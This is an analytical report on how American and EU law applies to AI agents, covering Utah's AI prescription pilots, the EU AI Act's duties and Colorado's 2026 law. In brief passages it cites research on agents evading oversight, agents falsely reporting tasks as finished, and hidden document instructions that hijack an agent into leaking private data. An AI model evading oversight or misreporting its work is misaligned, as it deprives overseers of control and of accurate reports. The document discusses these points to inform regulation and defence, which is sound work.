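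The FDA authorises a device for a particular use, such as detecting one eye disease in adults with diabetes. The maker tests the software on such patients, and the agency judges whether the results support that use. This process fits an open-ended agent badly, because no set of tests could cover everything the agent might do. A patient might ask it about a rash, then about her insulin dose, and then have it message her doctor.

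A developer could state a narrow use for an agent and block all others, but the agent would lose much of its flexibility. The developer could instead sell a general assistant and disclaim medical use, although many customers will ask it medical questions anyway. The FDA can look past a disclaimer, but it has less evidence of a medical purpose when the design and advertising are general too. Britain has a similar gap for assistants sold for "wellbeing".

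Software also changes after the FDA authorises it. Since 2022 the agency has had express statutory power to approve some future changes in advance, under a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each could bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A company might use such a plan to retrain an image-reading program for a new type of camera.

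Such plans work less well for agents because other parties make some of the changes, and the agent's maker may not have foreseen them. For example, an outside company may update the language model, or a connected database may start to return results in a different format. The plan also has to keep the device within its intended use, so it could let a company improve an agent that adjusts insulin, but not turn it into one that also treats depression.

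Federal health agencies have begun to work with agents. ARPA-H, the HHS agency that funds ambitious medical research, has a programme, Advocate, to build agentic AI for managing cardiovascular disease, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The FDA announced agents for its own staff in December 2025. Neither step sets requirements for companies that sell agents.

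### Record software and insurance decisions

HHS regulates some AI through certification of the software hospitals use to keep patient records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts in some Medicare payments. A 2024 rule known as HTI-1 requires developers of certified software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply with it, including what each tool is for, what data its developer trained it on, and how the developer tested it for accuracy and fairness. In December 2025 HHS proposed to drop this requirement, often called the "model card" rule, as part of a wider cut in certification duties.

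The information would help a hospital choose an agent, but it describes the tool in general, so a doctor could not use it to find out why the agent ignored a particular patient's kidney test. The rule covers tools that the record developer supplies, so an agent that a hospital buys elsewhere and connects to its records may come with no such information.

CMS deals more directly with who makes a decision. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits, mainly to people over 65. They may use algorithms to help decide whether to cover a treatment, but they must consider the individual patient's circumstances. Before a plan refuses a treatment as medically unnecessary, a physician or another suitable health professional must review the case. A plan therefore can't end payment for a nursing home stay on day 15 just because an algorithm predicts that a typical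 patient will need 14 days.

CMS has also brought AI into traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly. In January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR in six states. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments that CMS considers prone to waste, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a request does not meet Medicare's rules. The companies earn a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to refuse requests and makes human review a weaker safeguard if the clinician works for them.

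California law applies a similar rule to health insurers. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's agent can still approve care without human review, like the mortgage agent that may approve loans but not refuse them. The law sets this limit for insurers, while the lender chose its own.

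### Who may diagnose and prescribe

A person who practises medicine without a state licence generally breaks the law. Software can't obtain that licence, and the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, opposes changing that. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* presents the association's new policy against licensing AI.

Prescribing has the same difficulty. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asks whether existing definitions of "prescriber" exclude AI unless a legislature says otherwise, and whether a pharmacy in one state should honour a renewal that an AI issued in another.

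States have begun to regulate AI in mental health care very differently. Nevada passed a law in 2025 that forbids AI systems to provide mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000, according to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. Therapists there may still use AI for administrative work if they independently review its output. Utah allows an AI to renew some psychiatric medicines.

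Utah can do this because its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree with a company to set aside a state rule temporarily, on conditions, if the agency responsible for that rule also signs. The *Utah Code* calls this a regulatory mitigation agreement. For most medical pilots, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which would normally act against unlicensed practice.

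### Renewing existing prescriptions

The first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a company whose AI talks to patients about their health. The parties signed the twelve-month agreement in October 2025, and the state announced the service in January 2026. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, such as opioids.

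Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out each step of a prescription renewal. A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system compares the photograph with a national prescription database and sends the case to a doctor if the database shows a newer dose. Otherwise it asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then sends the renewal to the patient's pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

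The original agreement reduced human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors would check every decision before a renewal reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they would check every decision afterwards. After that, they would review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

Under that design, 250 patients would have provided little more than one case per drug on average, because Doctronic's list had 191 drugs. Good results with common cholesterol pills could have moved the AI to the next phase for heart drugs it had hardly handled. The office has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office also removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

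Financial regulators mostly let a firm decide what its agent may do. In Utah, the limits are part of the company's agreement with the state, and the waiver protects the company only while it keeps to them. If the AI renewed an opioid prescription, the division could treat that as unlicensed practice. A prescription has fixed fields, as an order for shares does, so the limits on each are about equally easy to check.

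It is harder to check whether a permitted renewal is wise. Lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug on the list, can raise potassium to dangerous levels, so doctors usually order blood tests for patients who take it. A patient may remember having a test but not its result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026 examined whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the health record held by the patient's usual provider. According to slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, the changes to the pilot include improved requirements on records and continuity of care.

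### Whose name is on the prescription

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician. The office says that this leaves an accountable practitioner behind each order and that licensing standards for physicians are "untouched". But in the Doctronic agreement, the division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A pharmacist can use the name to contact the doctor but cannot assume that the doctor knew about the renewal.

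The agreement leaves patients' legal remedies in place, so they can still sue. The office now requires companies either to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to insure themselves. This may protect patients better than the doctor's licence does, at least when they can prove that the AI caused the harm.

Doctronic has promised to log "every decision point" in the system and keep the log available for review. This is closer to action lineage than what most financial firms are required to provide. However, the agreement also exempts the AI from a state rule requiring telehealth providers to make medical records available to patients. Unless another law gives the patient access, the company and the state could know much more about a bad renewal than she does.

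### Early results

In May 2026 Doctronic reported on its first five months, when doctors were still checking every case. Fierce Healthcare gives the main figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests the AI recommended for renewal | 72% |
| Recommended renewals that the first doctor accepted | 91% |
| Recommended renewals that the first or a second doctor found appropriate | 97% |
| Requests the AI did not approve and sent to a doctor | 28% |
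| Those referrals that doctors considered correct | 69% |
| Those referrals that doctors considered too cautious | 31% |

Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would want more information in about 65 of these cases, and in about 22 neither doctor would find the renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had collected. The 97% figure is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. However, according to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

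Doctronic's own doctors conducted the review, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation. About three months into the service, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

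The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. This order makes sense for safety, but it means the state would have to decide whether to loosen oversight before it knew how much patients benefited.

Doctronic can adjust how cautious the AI is. After doctors had called some referrals unnecessary, one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. A more permissive system might be better, but the earlier results would no longer apply to it. An FDA change plan would require the company to test such a change by a method agreed in advance. Utah's agreement provides for updates and continued monitoring but does not require the company to repeat the first phase after an update.

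Another company, Legion Health, has stricter targets for its psychiatric renewals. Its AI must agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% would miss both targets. Doctronic's own agreement lists how often its AI matches doctors' decisions as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

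### Starting new treatment

On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their faces. The AI grades the acne and recommends a treatment. It may choose only from a short list of creams and gels and may not prescribe pills or hormones. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

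*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. Doctors then review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and later check a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser instead says the second stage covers about 500 further patients.

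The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent doctors must approve each prescription. To advance, the AI must match the doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a case it should have blocked. The final stage involves monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. A serious injury or system failure at any stage returns the pilot to full human review.

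Nolla's clinical task is narrower than Doctronic's, and a mistake with an acne cream will usually do less harm than one with a heart drug. But Nolla's AI makes more of the decision, because it makes the first choice of treatment, whereas Doctronic's checks whether an earlier doctor's choice still holds. Nolla's AI also analyses photographs to grade a disease, so it probably could not use the FDA's exclusion for decision support even while doctors approve every prescription. Utah can set aside only its own rules, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) leaves Nolla responsible for any federal permission it needs.

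Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that Utah added three more pilots in October, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It also argued that prescription renewals are not routine, because each one requires a clinician to consider the dose, side effects and other drugs. Without that review, the board said, a patient who keeps renewing may stay on an unsuitable medicine for years.

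The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that other medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They described the board's role as advisory. Officials addressed the immediate safety concern, but not the objection to later phases, in which doctors would no longer approve renewals in advance. The board now has a working group that reviews proposals with the office, and Nolla's plan went through that process.

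The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, objects to using agreement rates as the main evidence, because a high rate does not by itself show that an AI is safe for all kinds of patients without a doctor's prior approval. These pilots can reveal common mistakes fairly quickly but may miss rare and dangerous ones. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,250 patients and no serious harm, that upper limit falls to about 0.24%, or one patient in about 400.

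Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, similarly complains that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. Sampling 10% of cases each month can show that an AI's performance is getting worse, but it would not help nine out of ten patients who receive a wrong renewal.

Supporters compare the AI with ordinary care, which is less careful than the board describes. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and that delays cause some people to stop taking their medicine. Compared with that, an AI that asks every patient about side effects might be an improvement even if it makes some mistakes. Rates of agreement between the AI and a reviewing doctor can't show whether it is, because they don't measure what would otherwise have happened to the patient. A better test would follow similar patients who renewed through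 the AI and through their usual clinics, and compare how many in each group were hospitalized or went without their medicine.

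## The EU AI Act applied to agents

The EU AI Act has no separate category for AI agents but applies to them through its general definitions. Companies that build or use agents for credit, recruitment and other sensitive decisions will have detailed duties from December 2027, and some lighter duties already apply. Legislators wrote most of the Act before agents were in wide use, and legal scholars disagree about how well it fits them.

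### How an agent comes under the Act

The mortgage agent meets the Act's broad definition of an AI system. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the existing definitions cover agents, but calls the Commission's thinking about agents "only preliminary".

One product can contain several AI systems. Nannini and colleagues think a product in which one agent delegates work to three specialist agents could count as one system or four, depending on whether the provider sells the specialists separately. The count matters because the provider has to assess each high-risk system.

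The Act bans a few practices. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. A sales agent that pressed confused elderly customers into ruinous purchases could breach them.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on what the provider intends it to do. An agent is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must pass an outside assessment under EU product safety law. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, education and judging creditworthiness. The mortgage agent would normally be high-risk because it judges creditworthiness.

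A lender could use the same general-purpose agent for credit decisions or just to sort its post. The European Commission addressed this classification problem in May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the draft wouldn't let a provider avoid high-risk status with a broad disclaimer. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the provider would have to exclude high-risk uses explicitly in its instructions, contracts and terms of service.

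Under the draft, the Commission would classify several linked AI systems as one system if each influences a decision. Its examples include agents that supply data to a decision-making system. On its own, the vendor's agent that misread the applicant's income might qualify for an exemption for preparatory tasks, but combined with the lender's agent, it would be part of a high-risk system. The strict duties would then apply, but the classification does not determine which company owes each duty.

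The guidelines will not be binding, but national authorities are likely to follow them. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have done so by early December. Companies would benefit from the guidelines. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40%. The share may now be lower because the study predates the Act's final text.

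### Transparency and the model underneath

Article 50 covers agents that interact with people, whether or not the agents are high-risk. Providers must design these agents so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers must also mark generated content in a way that software can recognise.

Nannini and colleagues argue that for agents this transparency duty extends beyond the user. Suppose the lender's agent emails an applicant's employer to confirm her salary. The employer never chose to use an AI system and may assume that a loan officer wrote the message. A chatbot's provider can put a notice on the screen, but an agent's provider has to ensure that the notice reaches everyone the agent decides to contact. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published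 guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026.

Most agents run on a general-purpose model that another company developed, and the Act gives that company separate duties. It must document the model, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can also determine whether it belongs.

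A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how model makers can comply. Gardhouse and colleagues report that 24 companies have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also test models with the kinds of tools an agent would have. This is useful for catching an agent that attacks computer networks but much less useful to a mortgage applicant, because the four risks don't include misread pay slips or ordinary discrimination in lending.

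### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them, largely because the technical standards that companies need were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models |
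| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 on transparency, and the Commission's powers to enforce the model makers' duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as judging creditworthiness |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under EU safety law, such as toys |

For another year, the Act will not require a European lender to keep logs of its mortgage agent or have a person oversee it, but financial and data protection law may require both.

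### Risk management

Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. For nearly all Annex III uses, including credit, the provider assesses its own system and no outside body has to approve it.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. This is hard when an agent chooses its own steps. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps has up to *k*^*n* possible paths. With ten tools and six steps, that is up to a million paths, and applicants might also submit different documents, so no provider could test every case.

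A provider can decide which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's confirmation. Nannini and colleagues call this division the automation boundary and argue that Article 9 requires providers to specify it, since autonomy is one of the system's known characteristics. For the mortgage agent, the boundary would run between approving and refusing. This reading is sensible, but the Act doesn't use the term, and a provider could describe the boundary much more loosely.

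Gardhouse and colleagues also think a continuous process suits agents better than a single test before sale. As an example of harm that appears only in use, they cite a study in which pricing software at German petrol stations learned to collude and raised margins at drivers' expense. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying technical information. A provider might argue that this excludes harm from other companies' agents.

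### Automatic logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Nannini and colleagues think the logs must allow a provider to reconstruct why an agent acted, including why it chose one tool over another or abandoned its first plan. In April 2026 they judged that none of the common toolkits for building agents produced a sufficient record. The logs also need to draw on the systems the agent acted on, because the agent's own account can be wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing a task when the computer system showed otherwise.

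The wording of Article 12 is less demanding than this. It requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose but does not expressly require a record of how one step led to another. A lender could argue that a list of times and actions is enough, even if it doesn't connect the false income figure to the refusal. Data protection law also discourages detailed logs, because a log detailed enough to explain a mortgage decision will contain a lot of personal information that the lender should not keep longer than necessary.

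### Human oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can understand it, monitor it, override its output and stop it, but only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

An emergency stop works only if a person or program can recognise when to use it. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that a provider can specify the warning signs in advance for an agent that meets unfamiliar situations. They also doubt that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, particularly when it works with other agents at high speed.

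Nannini and colleagues add that an agent may evade oversight even when its instructions forbid it, for example because its training rewarded evasion, so they conclude that the controls must be outside the model. They think checking afterwards will not be enough for actions that are hard to reverse, such as a payment or an email to an outsider, if the remaining risk is unacceptable. A person would then have to approve the action first.

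While an agent waits for approval of an action, the proposed software would suspend only the steps that depend on that action. While a loan officer checked an applicant's income, for example, a mortgage agent could still order a valuation of the house but could not decide on the loan. The software therefore needs a record of which steps depend on which, and a plain log does not contain one.

A lender may leave a well-designed control switched off, and Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on deployers to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. Article 26 does require deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. An authority could reasonably treat a lender as in breach if it ignored an instruction to review every refusal. The gap is wider when the instructions are vague or when oversight requires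 complex systems that the lender would have to build.

The person in charge also risks becoming what the legal scholar Melanie Fink calls a "liability sponge", someone blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A loan officer with thirty seconds for each refusal would be in that position.

### Accuracy and security

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Act does not set a minimum. Gardhouse and colleagues expect the technical standards to offer measures without thresholds. A vendor could more easily state how often its agent reads a pay slip correctly than how accurately it handles an entire application.

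Robustness means that a system keeps working properly when conditions change or something goes wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness suits agents better than accuracy, because it doesn't require a single right answer. They object that the Act ties robustness mainly to technical faults and remedies such as backup systems. A backup would help if the income-checking service went offline, but not if the agent pursued its goal in a way nobody intended.

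Nannini and colleagues draw a strict security rule from Article 15, that providers should restrict an agent through its tools rather than its instructions. To stop an agent from deleting files, the provider should remove that ability from its tools. Telling the model "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may ignore the instruction or an attacker may override it. Similarly, an agent that only summarises a person's email should be able to read the inbox but not send anything. Nannini and colleagues also recommend granting access for each action when the agent needs it, so that it doesn't hold permanent passwords to several systems.

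This would not solve every problem with the mortgage agent, which needs to send email to request documents. Nannini and colleagues cite research on agents that do harm using only permissions they legitimately hold, and report that current defences do not prevent it. Gardhouse and colleagues find a related weakness in Article 15. The attacks it lists mostly involve tampering with data, models or inputs, whereas someone who hijacks an agent may cause harm through a series of steps that each look innocent.

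### When someone changes the system

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system that someone else built if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or makes it high-risk by changing its purpose. For example, a lender that buys a general office agent and sets it to judge mortgage applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The lender then takes on the duties of risk management, logging, oversight and accuracy.

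A company that turns another provider's agent into a high-risk system may know too little about the agent to meet the obligations that follow. The Digital Omnibus therefore strengthened the original provider's duty to help. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. These duties don't apply if it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A well-drafted exclusion can therefore keep an office agent out of the high-risk category and also free its maker from helping a lender that ignores the exclusion.

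A further difficulty is that agents can change without anyone modifying them. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to three kinds of change.

- **Expected adaptation.** An agent that chooses among tools the provider has documented and tested is working as designed, so there is no modification.
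- **Continued training.** An agent whose model keeps learning from its work may need a new assessment if the provider did not plan and test for this.
- **Gradual drift.** An agent may build up memories over many cases or start to combine its tools in ways nobody expected. This is the hardest kind to judge, because there may be no single moment of change.

For example, the mortgage agent might record in its memory that loan officers often overruled its approvals of self-employed applicants, and begin to refer nearly all such applicants. The provider could detect this only if it knew how the agent used to behave. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, and to compare its behaviour with its results in the original tests.

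Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers about the information and access it needs. The provider cannot have such an agreement with the supplier of a tool that the agent discovers only during a task.

Deployers have fewer duties than providers. Article 26 requires them to monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk and tell people that it is being used on them. A lender that uses AI to judge creditworthiness must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using it, and must send the results to the authority. An applicant who is refused will be able to ask for a clear explanation of the system's part in the decision. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act requires too little of deployers, who choose an agent's tools and permissions and may have the most control over what it does.

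### Strict rules or badly fitting ones

Nannini and colleagues write for companies that want to comply with the Act. They take its requirements as fixed and work out what each one means for an agent, often interpreting them strictly. Their main conclusion is that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace does not meet the requirements, so the provider can't lawfully sell it in the EU. They described this as the current legal position in April 2026, four months before the duties were due to apply. The Omnibus has since delayed the high-risk rules, so they won't bar such an agent from the market until December 2027 at the earliest.

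Gardhouse and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in March, ask whether the Act's requirements would control agents even if companies met them. They conclude that the Act treats AI as a fixed product with a stable purpose, while an agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings at a given time.

The two papers agree that the definition of an AI system covers agents and that makers of tools largely fall outside the Act, and both want more official guidance. Nannini and colleagues describe the mismatch between gradual drift and a law built around single changes as the deepest tension in the current framework.

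Nannini and colleagues disagree with Gardhouse and colleagues mainly about what it means when current technology cannot show why an agent acted or whether it has drifted. Nannini and colleagues see an engineering problem that the provider must solve before selling the agent, while Gardhouse and colleagues see evidence that the law assumes a degree of control that may not be possible. Nannini and colleagues' stricter reading seems right for security, because the general wording of Article 15 can support limits on an agent's tools. It is less convincing for harm that arises between several companies' agents, because even a broad reading of a provider's duties cannot bind a company outside the Act's scope.

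If the requirements are sound, the EU mainly needs to finish the technical standards, which were due by the end of 2026, and add guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues warn that the draft standards do not cover agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up between sessions, or tools discovered during a task. If the requirements themselves are the problem, legislators would have to change the Act or rely more on other law. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, instead suggest moving oversight to the layer of software that coordinates agents, which is where the lender's agent accepted the vendor's figure in the mortgage example.

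### Who enforces the Act

Gardhouse and colleagues add most on enforcement, which Nannini and colleagues give less attention. National authorities will enforce the high-risk duties, usually through the financial supervisor for a bank, while the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office also supervises an agent if the same company developed both the agent and its model. A lender's agent built on another company's model could therefore involve both a national authority and the AI Office, and neither would automatically see the whole system.

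The authorities can demand documents and data, inspect premises without notice, obtain source code under certain conditions and order a system off the market. The Commission's enforcement powers over models began on 2 August 2026, the same day the transparency rules took effect, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

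Learning that something has gone wrong is harder. Providers must report a serious incident once they link it to their system, but with an agent the cause may lie in the model, a tool, the deployer's settings or another company's agent. Each company may have only part of the evidence. Anyone can complain to a national authority, but the Act gives people no right to sue, so a refused applicant would have to sue under another law.

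The disagreement between the two papers matters more in practice because providers assess their own compliance. A cautious provider that followed Nannini and colleagues might hold an agent back for years, while a competitor that read the same articles loosely could declare its agent compliant and sell it. The law would restrain only the cautious provider until an authority examined the competitor's agent.

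### The Spanish data protection authority's guidance

Data protection law already applies in full. On 18 February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published 71 pages of guidance on how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to agents. Nannini and colleagues describe it as the first guidance from an EU data protection authority to focus on how agents work as well as on what they produce.

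The AEPD holds that an organisation that deploys an agent and decides why and how it uses personal data remains legally responsible for what the agent does with that data, even when the agent acts autonomously. A Spanish lender, for example, could not defend the misuse of an applicant's pay slips by saying that the agent chose to do it. The Dutch authority took a similar position the same month.

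The guidance also treats an agent's memory as a particular risk. An organisation should keep memories from different users and tasks apart, set strict limits on how long the agent retains them, and be able to erase a person's data on request. If the mortgage agent stored the false income figure, it might reuse the figure when the applicant reapplied. Separate, erasable memory would let the lender remove the figure and would also make drift easier to control.

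Its most practical advice is a "rule of 2", under which an agent without human oversight should have at most two of three abilities: handling input from untrusted sources, accessing sensitive data, and taking actions that affect people. The idea began as a security warning by the programmer Simon Willison, and Meta later adapted it for agents. An attacker can hide instructions in a document, and an agent with all three abilities might follow them and send private data to the attacker.

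The mortgage agent has all three abilities: it reads documents from outsiders, sees applicants' finances and sends applicants decisions. Under the AEPD's rule, the lender would need to remove one of these abilities or have a person oversee the agent. For example, the agent could prepare letters and a loan officer could send them. The officer could then stop the refusal, but might not notice that the income was wrong.

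## General AI statutes in American states

Colorado passed the American state law closest to the EU's approach, but repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, in force from 1 January 2027, gives people rights after technology has influenced an important decision about them, but requires much less of companies beforehand. California has limited what a company can argue in court when its AI causes harm, which matters for agents in every industry.

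### How Colorado replaced its 2024 act

Colorado's first AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, regulated "high-risk" AI systems used in decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and housing. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators met in August 2025 to revise it but could not agree on changes, so they postponed it to 30 June 2026.

The AI company xAI then challenged the act in federal court. On 27 April 2026 the court issued a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement during the case (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which had broad bipartisan support (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

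The 2024 act's most demanding duties would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. The new law drops all three duties, as the law firm Davis Polk points out. Other laws still forbid lenders to discriminate, but the new law doesn't require them to look for problems before anyone complains. An applicant knows only about her own refusal, so she can't tell whether an agent misreads the same kind of pay slip every week.

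### What counts as a decision

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The definition does not mention AI, so it can cover an old scoring formula as well as an agent. It excludes calculators, databases and tools used only to summarise or draft material for human review. It also excludes chatbots that are not intended for important decisions and whose terms of use prohibit using them that way.

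The law applies to "consequential decisions", which it defines as decisions, determinations or actions that affect a person's access to education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services. Some decisions about price and terms also count if they are likely to limit that access.

The technology must also "materially influence" the decision, which means its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. An agent that refuses a mortgage by itself clearly meets this test. Cases in which a person makes the final decision are doubtful. ZwillGen notes that Colorado has no general exclusion for decisions that people review, though a company might argue that the technology had no material influence if a reviewer examined every case and used independent judgment.

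The attorney general must write rules to implement the law. In August he proposed two tests of material influence, and the law firm Seyfarth called the choice between them the most important unresolved issue. An interim draft of 6 October adopted one of the tests. The draft also presumes material influence whenever the decision-maker saw an output about the person and the decision matched it. A company can rebut the presumption, for example with contemporaneous evidence that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

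Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A careful loan officer will often agree with an accurate tool, so the rule would penalise accuracy. The logic is sound, but an applicant cannot prove that the officer simply followed the tool, whereas the lender can keep a note of what the officer read. Putting the burden of proof on the lender therefore seems fair, as long as a short note is enough to meet it.

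### Actions outside the law

The word "action" in the definition seems to suit agents, which act as well as recommend. But the action must be about a person and affect access in one of the seven areas. The table applies the law's text, and in one case the August draft rules, to some things a lender's or bank's agent might do.

| What the agent does | Likely position under the 2026 law |
|---|---|
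| Refuses a mortgage application | Covered |
| Sends a refusal that a loan officer has already decided on | Sending the letter is not covered, but a tool that influenced the officer may be |
| Changes a customer's postal address | Not covered, as a routine task |
| Changes an applicant's recorded income, which leads to a refusal | Probably covered, because the changed figure affects the outcome |
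| Sends a customer's money to the wrong account | Doubtful |
| Freezes an account on suspicion of fraud | Probably not covered, because the law excludes fraud prevention |
| Pays the bank's own supplier twice | Not covered |

It is unclear whether the law would cover the misdirected payment. The August draft counts "transmitting or exchanging funds" as a financial service, so the transfer could be covered. However, a customer's main rights depend on an "adverse outcome", meaning a decision that denied or reduced her access to a service or gave her materially worse terms. A transfer to the wrong account does none of these directly, so she would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on payments.

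In the mortgage example, the lender might argue that its agent only communicated a decision, a task the law treats as routine. That argument would fail if no person had decided on the application before the agent sent the refusal.

### Notice, correction and human review

Before covered technology influences a decision, a lender must tell people that it uses the technology. A prominent public notice, such as a link beside the application form, is enough. If the result is adverse, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision in plain language, state the technology's role and explain the person's rights. Creditors can combine this explanation with the notice that federal lending law already requires.

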